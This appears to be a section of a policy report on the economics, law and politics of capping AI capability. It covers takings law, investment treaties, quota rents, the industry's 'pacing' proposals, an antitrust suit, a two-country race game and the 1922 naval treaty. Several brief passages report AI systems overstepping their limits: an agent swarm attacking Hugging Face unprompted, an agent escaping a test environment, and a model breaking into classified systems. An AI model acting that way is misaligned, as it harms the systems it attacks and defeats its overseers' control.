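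Companies that supplied ships and services to the rigs sued within days, and on 22 June Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order and Reasons* (2010), he wrote that the companies would probably succeed in showing that the decision was arbitrary. The department had not explained why a failure on one rig made all 33 dangerous, or why it set the threshold at 500 feet when its own report discussed the risks beyond 1,000. It had not considered suspending rigs one by one until they met new safety rules. It had also implied that outside engineers endorsed the moratorium, and eight of them publicly said they did not. Feldman did not find that the government had taken anyone's property.

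The victory did not last, because on 12 July the department imposed a new halt based on the type of drilling equipment instead of water depth, as Dittrick reported in the *Oil & Gas Journal*. It lifted that halt in October, after issuing stricter safety rules.

Forecasts of the effect on jobs varied widely. An industry estimate in Hart Energy's *Rigs, Jobs Leave GoM* put the number of affected jobs at 29,700 to 46,200, assuming that each rig job supported four others. A federal report in September put the temporary loss at up to 8,000 to 12,000 jobs, according to IADC's *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*. Louisiana politicians objected to the federal report's methods and complained that the government had studied the question only after imposing the moratorium.

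After the spill, BP set up a $100 million fund for idle rig workers, separate from its $20 billion fund for other victims. The charity running it expected up to 9,000 applications for grants of $3,000 to $30,000. Claims Journal (2010) reported that the charity had received only 356 nine days before the deadline, because employers had kept many workers on during the drilling halt. Companies usually keep idle staff when they expect to resume soon and cannot easily replace them. AI developers would probably do the same in a six-month pause, but few could pay idle researchers through a ban lasting decades.

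An AI regulator could expect a lawsuit like the one Feldman decided. If one company's model caused a disaster and an agency stopped all training above 10^25 FLOP, the other companies would ask what was wrong with their models and why the agency had chosen that number. The agency would struggle to explain the number. A limit that Congress wrote into law would be safer in court, because judges do not review statutes for arbitrariness in the same way they review agency decisions.

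### When American law requires payment

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". The government nearly always has to pay when it physically seizes something. In 2015 the Supreme Court applied this rule to raisins that growers had to hand over under a scheme to support prices.

A rule that merely limits what owners may do with their property is a taking only in some circumstances. Since *Penn Central* (1978), a case about building an office tower above a New York railway station, courts have weighed three things:

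- how much the rule costs the owner
- how far it upsets expectations on which the owner had reasonably invested
- what kind of action it is, since a general rule for the public good is easier to defend than something close to a seizure

In *Lucas* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the government must usually pay the owner when a rule removes all economic use of a piece of land, without courts weighing the public interest behind the rule. The Court added that owners of other kinds of property should expect that a new regulation might make their goods worthless.

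Businesses that sued for compensation after the government closed their market have mostly lost. Kansas banned alcohol in the 1880s, and a brewer named Peter Mugler complained that his $10,000 brewery was now worth $2,500. The Supreme Court ruled in 1887 that the state owed him nothing. In 1979 it upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers, including feathers that traders already owned, and called the loss of future profits "a slender reed" for a takings claim. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) it ruled that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. The owners of the Barnwell nuclear fuel reprocessing plant sued over President Carter's deferral of commercial reprocessing and lost in 1988.

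AI investors would have particular trouble with the second *Penn Central* factor, interference with investment-backed expectations. Anthropic's prospectus has about 94 pages of risk factors and warns of "existential risks to society". A shareholder who bought after reading that could hardly claim to be surprised by regulation.

### When investors can sue under a treaty

Foreign investors can sometimes also seek compensation through international arbitration. Thousands of treaties let an investor from one member country bring a claim against another member's government, arguing that a new rule amounts to expropriation or that the government broke a commitment and treated the investor unfairly. Vattenfall, a Swedish company, could bring a claim against Germany because both countries belonged to the Energy Charter Treaty, but RWE could not because it was a German company operating in Germany.

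Whether a foreign AI investor could bring a treaty claim against the United States over a ban depends on the investor's nationality. SoftBank put $30 billion into OpenAI, but the United States has no treaty with Japan that would let SoftBank bring one. Singapore has a trade agreement with the United States that allows arbitration, and its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, has invested in Anthropic. Many newer agreements state that fair rules to protect health or safety will rarely count as expropriation, and many have exceptions for national security. In 2016, the tobacco company Philip Morris lost its claim against Uruguay over cigarette warnings.

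Arbitrators can still be more generous than national courts. In 2022 a tribunal ordered Italy to pay the British oil company Rockhopper €190 million, plus interest, after a ban on drilling near the coast stopped an offshore project that had never produced oil. The award was several times what Rockhopper had spent. Another panel annulled it in 2025 because of a problem with one of the arbitrators, so it is weak evidence of how future tribunals will rule, but investors can at least try to recover expected profits. States that agreed to ban superintelligence could bar such claims among themselves in the same treaty.

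### What this implies for chips, data centres and shares

Chips have the strongest legal protection, because a government might want to confiscate them and would almost certainly have to pay if it did. A million H100s would cost about $31 billion at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, though the price falls as newer chips appear. Requiring owners to keep their chips in monitored buildings, as MIRI's draft does, is less likely to count as a taking, because the owners could still run existing AI models on them and charge customers.

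Data centre owners would have weaker claims to compensation. A finished data centre can serve existing models or do other computing, so it would lose only part of its value. The harder cases are half-built sites that make sense only if demand for AI keeps growing. They resemble the German investments made after the 2010 extension, except that no government had promised the builders anything. A government might still choose to cover part of these losses, as rich countries paid poorer ones to give up CFCs. Doing so would cost far less than paying for lost growth and might win over some lenders and construction unions.

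Shareholders would have almost no claim for a fall in the price of their shares. Canada, Germany and the United States did not compensate shareholders for such losses in the cases above, and the sums involved in AI make such payments unlikely. Covering the valuation gaps of OpenAI and Anthropic alone would cost about $2.2 trillion, nearly a third of what the US government spends in a year. Returning investors' original money would cost much less. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its public share sale and still had $131 billion of it, so the company could repay most of its investors' money itself.

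Investors have absorbed losses on this scale before. American technology shares lost about $5 trillion when the internet bubble burst between 2000 and 2002, and nobody compensated the owners. Those owners had no one in particular to blame, but a government would have chosen to impose a freeze, and pension savers who lost money could vote against it.

A promise to compensate shareholders in full would also encourage investment in the race for superintelligence, because investors would know that taxpayers would cover their losses if a ban came. A government that expects to impose a limit therefore has reason to announce early which costs it will cover, and to exclude anything companies spend after the announcement on going past the limit.

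## Who in the AI industry would fight a cap, and who would gain from one?

A freeze on AI capability could cost OpenAI's shareholders hundreds of billions of dollars, while everyone alive would share its main benefit, a lower risk of catastrophe. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why governments so often side with the few against the many. When a group lobbies successfully, all its members benefit whether or not they helped pay. Each member therefore has a reason to leave the work to others, especially in a large group, where one person's contribution makes almost no difference.

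In simple terms, a member of a group will pay for a campaign alone if

F × V > C

where V is what the whole group would gain, F is that member's share and C is the cost of the campaign. Suppose an AI rule would cost developers $100 billion and a $100 million campaign would certainly defeat it. A company facing a quarter of the cost would save $25 billion, 250 times what it spent. Now suppose the same rule is worth $200 billion to 200 million adults, or $1,000 each. None of them would spend $100 million to gain $1,000, so the rule could fail even though the public has twice as much at stake.

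Import limits keep sugar more expensive in the United States than elsewhere, which costs each American about $10 a year. Most shoppers don't notice, but a few thousand farms and processors gain hundreds of thousands of dollars each on average, and they lobby hard to keep the limits.

Scattered majorities sometimes win. The political scientist James Q. Wilson pointed out that a scandal or a skilled campaigner can make people pay attention, as Ralph Nader did for car safety in the 1960s. Olson's theory also doesn't predict what a small group will want, so the few companies that could organise against a limit on AI could just as easily organise for one if they expected to profit from it.

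### How a company can profit from a limit

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described in 1983 how moral campaigners can support the same rule as businesses that profit from it. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported it because they thought the sales were wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked it because it shut their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban.

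Businesses often get what they want through the details of a rule. In 1977 Congress in effect required new coal power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, but power companies could have achieved much of that more cheaply by buying low-sulphur coal from the West. The scrubber rule protected eastern mines, whose coal was high in sulphur. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's account to AI, describing safety campaigners as the Baptists and the heads of AI companies as bootleggers seeking a government-protected cartel. His firm invests in AI start-ups, which such a cartel would hurt.

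The most direct way to profit from a cap is quota rent, the extra profit that permitted producers earn when the cap makes their product scarce. Suppose companies sell 100 million units of a product at $40 each and make no profit, because competition has pushed the price down to their cost. If a government then caps output at 80 million units and buyers bid the price up to $55, the companies earn $15 per unit, or $1.2 billion in total.

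The oil exporters' group OPEC has tried to earn this kind of rent since 1982, when it began setting output quotas for its members. Members want quotas because scarce oil sells for more, but once the price rises, each can earn more by pumping extra oil while the others hold back. The political scientist Jeff Colgan found that OPEC exceeded its quotas 96% of the time between 1982 and 2009. For several years Saudi Arabia made up for the others' cheating by cutting its own output from about 10 million barrels a day to under 3 million. In late 1985 it gave up and began pumping much more, and the oil price fell by more than half within months.

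OPEC's members also had reason to inflate the oil reserve figures behind their quotas. Several announced huge increases in reserves during the 1980s without matching discoveries, and outside analysts suspected they wanted larger quotas.

### Which AI companies would lose and which might gain

A limit on AI capability would not automatically create quota rent, because it restricts how good a model may be and not how much of it a company may sell. Competitors that reached the limit would still push prices down.

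Existing AI companies would earn rent, or profit above the competitive level, if the law also kept newcomers out, which could happen by accident. Under MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, the owner of an existing model trained with 10^26 FLOP could keep selling it, but no newcomer could lawfully train an equivalent with the same methods. If algorithms kept becoming six times more efficient each year, as they have recently, they would make up that hundredfold difference in about two and a half years, or longer if MIRI's restrictions on research worked. Until then, only other existing models would hold prices down, including open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

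| Type of firm | Main loss from a freeze | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google) | Most of the growth investors paid for | Less spending on new models; protection if newcomers can't train equivalents |
| Challengers (Meta, SpaceXAI) | The chance to overtake | Time to catch up, if the limit is above their current models |
| Open-weight developers | The right to release, if the law requires control over every copy | Customers, if closed models stop improving |
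| Chip makers | Sales for training and research | Very little |
| Cloud companies | Growth in training contracts; value of their stakes in developers | Fees for running existing models in monitored data centres |
| Business users | Better tools later | Stable products, and lower prices if developers still compete |

Chip makers have the clearest reason to fight a cap. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computation in 2024, only about $2 billion of which went to running models for customers. A freeze would remove much of the other roughly $5 billion in demand unless use of existing models grew enough to replace it.

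Whether challengers would fight a cap or gain from one depends almost entirely on where it is set. A limit just above the leaders' present models would let Meta catch up, but a low limit on training computation could leave it permanently behind. Google belongs in several categories because it develops frontier models, designs chips, rents out computing power and owns part of Anthropic.

Given these interests, leading developers would probably resist a freeze but might accept a rule that slowed all of them equally. Chip makers and open-weight developers would probably oppose both.

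### What OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Like their chief scientist before them, they suggest perplexity, a measure of text prediction, as a shared yardstick.

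In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that Altman and Brockman did not give a number for the first limit or say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They did write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. But a limit that rises whenever safeguards improve would regulate superintelligence, whereas the 2025 Statement would prohibit it until scientists broadly agreed it was safe.

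Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had begun to advance much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet. He proposed evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. He stressed that "pacing" did not mean halting training or technical progress.

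His second essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, appeared on the same day as OpenAI's and proposed five principles for American legislation:

- **Risk assessment:** companies assess the dangers each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally.
- **Testing and auditing:** government agencies or licensed outside organisations test the models.
- **Embedded evaluators:** outsiders get roughly the access of an employee.
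- **A speed limit:** companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
- **Pacing the frontier:** the law governs how fast capabilities advance.

Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. He would also let the government block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, explains that Amodei would rather block models whose safeguards have not kept up with their capabilities than cap the computation companies use for AI research.

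Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

### How much the companies have given up

Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a model that advances the frontier to improve future models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI says its pause in September,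 after an agent escaped from a test environment, came "at a real competitive cost".

Two analyses estimate how long these measures would delay more powerful AI. The waits in the table apply to every new frontier model, but the training delay happens only once.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
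| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months for AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work | Lifland |
| One six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model built by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so neither analysis is independent confirmation of the other. In the paper's calculation, a wait causes relatively little delay because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

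Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. By Gould and Bostock's figures, gaining one year would require a waiting period of almost six months, if the delay grew in proportion to the wait. Lifland welcomes a waiting period but wants a longer one, after an immediate pause. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

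Investors did not seem worried. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the second essay. A share price can move for many reasons in one morning, but a plan that threatened most of the company's growth would normally push it down.

### The slowdown lawsuit

Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with Amodei on the day of his September essay. Six days later, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California, seeking to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this makes subscriptions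 worth less.

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output, because buyers then pay more or get less. The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they object to the "shortcut" of replacing individual responsibility with collective restraint.

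The subscribers will have to prove an agreement, and executives who praise the same essay on the same day have not necessarily made one. OpenAI announced that it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety measures, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), but companies can do that without promising to develop more slowly.

Under Olson's theory, customers who pay perhaps $20 a month are unlikely to sue, because each has little at stake. A class action can overcome this by combining many small claims, from which the lawyers can take a share if they win. These customers can therefore become an organised opponent of a slowdown.

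### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Some senators had already tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

The Trump administration was hostile to AI companies' request for antitrust exemptions. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that in his personal view "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360 ran the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some opponents of large technology companies agreed, including Hanley and Rao (2026),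 who call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption, but many wanted government guidance. For example, the Justice Department can issue a business review letter saying whether it currently intends to challenge a company's plan. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller likewise thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

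One of the Chamber's experts warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited a 1978 Supreme Court case against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected this defence. AI companies that agreed to hold back better models would have similar trouble defending the agreement on safety grounds, even if their concern was sincere.

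A legal limit would mostly avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a statute do not need an agreement with one another. Companies that want everyone to slow down therefore have a reason to lobby for legislation.

### Money in politics

Most of the industry's political money has gone to groups that want light regulation. Andreessen's firm and Brockman were among the largest backers of Leading the Future, a group of political committees that started in August 2025. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year, which is a ten-thousandth of OpenAI's valuation in November 2026. The group wants one national set of AI rules to replace differing state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored a New York safety law for frontier models. Meta set up its own committees and gave them tens of millions of dollars.

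In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, compared with Meta's $26 million.

Brockman used his own money to help fund a campaign against the sponsor of a state safety law about a year before he signed an essay asking for limits. A donor can consistently oppose state laws and support national ones, but the essay has so little detail that it is hard to tell which real bill he would support.

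Companies also disagree about the rules for open-weight models. In July, more than 1,100 AI workers asked the government to help pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief reports that nearly every major technology company had signed a letter days earlier urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI.

### Accusations of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, the commentator Trent (2026) accuses Anthropic of attempting it and thinks that talk of the "frontier" protects the leading companies from competition. Anthropic's earlier proposals had drawn similar suspicions. In June, Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that critics would accuse the company of locking in its own dominance or using frightening scenarios as marketing.

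Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, partly accepts this but notes that Anthropic makes such sacrifices only some of the time. Amodei also wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is consistent with a sincere attempt to overcome competitive pressure, but also with the aims of a cartel.

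Yandle's scrubber example suggests looking at the details, which differ between the two companies. OpenAI published a framework for federal AI rules in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the framework for specifying preemption, which would stop states from making their own rules, in far more detail than thresholds, measurements or the bodies that would assess models. OpenAI would soon benefit from escaping state laws, while the parts of the framework that might restrict it remain unfinished.

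Anthropic's proposals fit the accusation less well. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also from June, opposed preemption unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as the company's own framework. Amodei now wants states to stay free to go further in most areas, and he says obeying an AI law should not protect a company from liability for harm it causes. A company trying only to escape regulation would ask for preemption and protection from liability. The waiting period would also burden leading developers most, because it applies to models much more capable than earlier ones.

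Other parts do suit Anthropic. It already has embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would add costs mainly for its competitors. Amodei backs three bills meant to restrain China's AI development, which could reduce American chip makers' sales and slow some of Anthropic's competitors. Each company has also defended a measurement method that works well for itself. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) explains that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens, so a simple perplexity limit would make them look closer to the threshold than OpenAI's. Anthropic's chief science officer then argued against such limits. His technical reasons are good, but a regulator should expect each company to notice the flaws in a method that hurt it.

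Part of the confusion comes from the word "pacing". In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that until someone defines how pacing would work, opponents will accuse supporters of wanting things they don't want, and supporters will claim benefits that would never arrive.

### The public and AI workers

Slower AI has broad public support in surveys. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep safety rules for AI even if this slowed development, and 9% preferred speed. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 Statement, commissioned another American survey that year, in which 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. In a YouGov survey commissioned by ControlAI in early 2025, 60% of British adults supported outlawing AI smarter than humans.

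Two of these surveys come from campaigners, and in none of them did pollsters ask people to accept a particular loss, such as a smaller pension. All the surveys predate the incidents and market listings of 2026. Most people who tell a pollster that AI should slow down will not choose a candidate on that basis, which is the weakness Olson described. A serious accident could change this faster than any campaign.

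AI workers are a smaller group and know more about the technology. Constantin counts 1,134 signatures on the July statement, from staff at OpenAI and other companies. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes its main request, for government support of an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The signatories mentioned intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Their employers endorsed the statement too, so workers were hardly defying them by signing it. The statement's request for tools also doesn't commit anyone to using them.

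Trent reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, agreed with him and put his own estimate of the chance above 10% within ten years. But the wider field was divided in the last very large survey, in 2023. AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers which pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 38% a faster one and the rest the current speed.

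Workers who own shares would lose money in a freeze, so their support for slowing down is more credible than a company's. They could also make a limit easier to enforce, because they would be among the first to know if their employer broke it.

### What a commercial base offers a regulator

AI's profits give opponents of a cap the money and motive to fight it, but a commercial industry also has companies that a government can regulate. A few developers build nearly all the leading American models. An agency can license these developers, put inspectors in their offices and fine them, which it could not do with thousands of anonymous programmers. The companies also have the expertise to write a workable test and to notice when a competitor cheats. DuPont's support for ending CFCs shows how useful a large producer can be once a rule suits its business.

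So far the leading developers have supported rules that would slow their competitors as well as themselves but still allow growth. A government could probably get them to accept testing, embedded evaluators and a modest wait between generations of models. It would probably get much less help from them with a freeze, which would remove most of what their investors paid for. Chip makers would probably fight either approach.

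A government could offer the leading AI companies protection from newcomers if they accept a cap. That would be worth a great deal to them, since they could then raise prices on existing models. But customers would pay more, and Meta and the open-weight developers would have good reason to call the arrangement a cartel. Letting any company build up to the same cap would avoid this, but it would also remove the leaders' main financial reason to accept one.

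Inspectors would have to watch the companies that asked for a limit as closely as those that fought it. Even a company that profits from the limit would gain by secretly training a slightly better model while the others held back, just as each OPEC member gains by pumping a little more oil.

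## Would rival governments hold back their own leading companies?

An American law could slow OpenAI, Anthropic and Google equally, but it would not slow their Chinese competitors. Alibaba, for example, has announced a roadmap toward superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. Governments increasingly treat such companies as national champions, which they support as instruments of state power or wealth. A government that restricts its own champion risks losing military power to a rival as well as customers. Members of the ozone treaty could refuse to trade with countries that stayed outside it, but a trade ban would be poor protection against a rival that had built a superintelligence.

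The American government has already restricted one of its leading AI companies when it saw a danger to itself. Miotti writes that the head of the National Security Agency, General Joshua Rudd, confirmed that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. When Anthropic released a scaled-back version called Fable 5, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic had to disable both. But the order only restricted who could use the models, and Anthropic kept developing better ones and has since released Fable 5.2.

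### A moratorium as a game between two countries

Critics of a moratorium often argue that a country does better to keep developing superintelligence whether or not its rival stops. If the rival stops, the country wins, and if the rival continues, the country at least keeps up. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when this is true. Anthony Aguirre, a co-author, heads the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 Statement. The paper therefore comes partly from campaigners for a moratorium, though readers can check its mathematics.

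In the model, two countries each decide once whether to race or pause, and then one of them builds superintelligence first. A country's payoff depends on how that turns out:

- If it wins and keeps control of its system, it gets 1.
- If its rival wins and keeps control, it gets 1 − W. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. When W is 1 the loser gets nothing, and when W is 0.7 the loser still gets 0.3, perhaps from new medicines.
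- If the winner loses control, both countries get −C, where C is the cost of the catastrophe.

A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. A country that pauses first makes its system safe and has no such risk. The expected payoff is

p × [s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − p) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

where p is the country's chance of winning, s is the chance that its own system would stay under control, and r is the same chance for its rival's system. Both s and r are 0.85 for a country that races and 1 for one that pauses.

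When both countries race or both pause, the leader's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead in capability and σ measures uncertainty about what building superintelligence would take. Racing while the other country pauses effectively adds 0.15 to Δ. If the countries are equally capable and σ is 0.1, that raises the racer's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

The table applies these formulas to two equal countries, A and B, with σ = 0.1 and W = 1, so the loser of the race gets nothing. It shows A's payoff at three levels of harm from a catastrophe.

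| Choices | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A races, B pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| A pauses, B races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, the critics are right. Each country gets more by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 0.28 instead of 0.50. When C is 10, A gets more by pausing even if B races. When C is 3, A does best by copying B. Both countries would then prefer a joint pause, but each will race if it expects the other to. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Trust, and it applies when C is between about 1.6 and about 8.9.

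A figure of 1.6 means that the catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Anyone who thinks the catastrophe could be human extinction would choose a much higher number. So if the model is roughly right, governments that keep racing either don't believe in the danger or don't trust each other.

Trust matters because a country gains little safety by pausing alone. The chance of catastrophe is 15% when both countries race and still about 12% when only one does. But when C is 3, a country that secretly races while its rival pauses lowers its own payoff from 0.50 to 0.33. Inspections would therefore help mainly by convincing each country that the other had really paused.

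An unequal race is harder to stop. If the leader is 0.2 ahead, it has an 88% chance of winning when both countries make the same choice. Once C passed about 1.4, the leader would pause whatever its rival did. The country behind would join the pause only if C were at least 3.6, because racing while the leader paused would raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

### How far the model can be trusted

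The model assumes that a pause only delays superintelligence and makes it safe. Two equal countries that pause each still have a 50% chance of building it first, so a joint pause is worth 0.50. This assumption suits a short moratorium that solves the safety problem, but a ban lasting decades would be worth less to governments that want the technology soon. If a joint pause were worth zero to them, C would have to reach about 5.7, instead of 1.6, before a country preferred pausing to racing against a rival that had paused. Zero is too low, since both countries would keep the AI they already have, but the true threshold for a long ban is probably well above 1.6.

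The model also leaves out the money companies earn while racing, which is central to the commercial objection. When C is 3, pausing beats racing against a paused rival by 0.17, or about a sixth of the value of winning safely. If racing also brought a government revenue, jobs and campaign donations worth more than that, the joint pause would break down. When C is 10, those benefits would have to be worth slightly more than winning safely. Commercial interests could therefore lead a moderately worried government to race, but would be unlikely to sway a very worried one.

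Other assumptions change the thresholds less. If the risk from racing is 5% instead of 15%, a joint pause becomes stable at a C of 2.9. If a safe loss still brings some benefits (a W of 0.7), the threshold is about 0.8, and doubling the uncertainty has nearly the same effect. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that real countries would choose repeatedly, that more than two might take part, and that politicians who face elections every few years may not pursue their country's long-term interest.

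One argument that they would is that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. The evidence is mostly from 2023 and 2024, when public letters attracted thousands of signatures, 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in Britain, and several governments founded AI safety institutes. These events show that officials had begun to take the risk seriously, but not that any government thought avoiding it was more important than winning the AI race.

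### The Washington Naval Treaty

Rival governments once agreed to limit a product they considered a main measure of national power. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning larger battleships, and their shipyards had orders for them. None could easily afford an arms race. Japan's navy took nearly a third of the government's budget in 1921, Britain was deep in debt, and the US Congress was tired of paying for ships.

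Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 with an offer to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers. Fifteen of them were unfinished, and the government had already spent about $330 million on those. He then named the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped in return. Japan asked for a fleet with 70% of the American tonnage. American codebreakers learned from its telegrams that it would settle for 60%, so Hughes held out for that. Japan accepted in exchange for a promise that the United States and Britain would build no new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific.

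The treaty of February 1922 set these limits on total tonnage:

| Country | Battleships and battlecruisers | Aircraft carriers | Ratio for battleships |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 tons | 135,000 tons | 5 |
| British Empire | 525,000 tons | 135,000 tons | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 tons | 81,000 tons | 3 |
| France | 175,000 tons | 60,000 tons | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 tons | 60,000 tons | 1.67 |

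Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, no new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The signatories also agreed not to start any battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, such as two that Britain could build to match the newest American and Japanese ships. The treaty had no inspectors, but a battleship took years to build in a yard that foreign attachés could usually watch, so governments expected to notice a violation.

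Shipbuilders suffered after the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Britain cancelled four battlecruisers months after ordering them. Newport News in Virginia lost its battleship contracts and turned to refitting an ocean liner and repairing railway locomotives. Cramp, in Philadelphia, stopped building ships in 1927, and Beardmore closed its yard near Glasgow in 1930. The treaty was only partly to blame, because orders for merchant ships had also collapsed after the First World War. The yards had little power to resist the treaty, since their own governments were the only buyers of battleships. AI companies would be in a stronger position because they have many millions of private customers.

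The builders did fight the next cap. In 1927 governments met in Geneva to limit cruisers, and three American shipbuilders paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, to work against an agreement. The talks failed, though mainly because the British and American navies wanted different kinds of cruiser. The public learned of the payments two years later, when Shearer sued the companies for more money.

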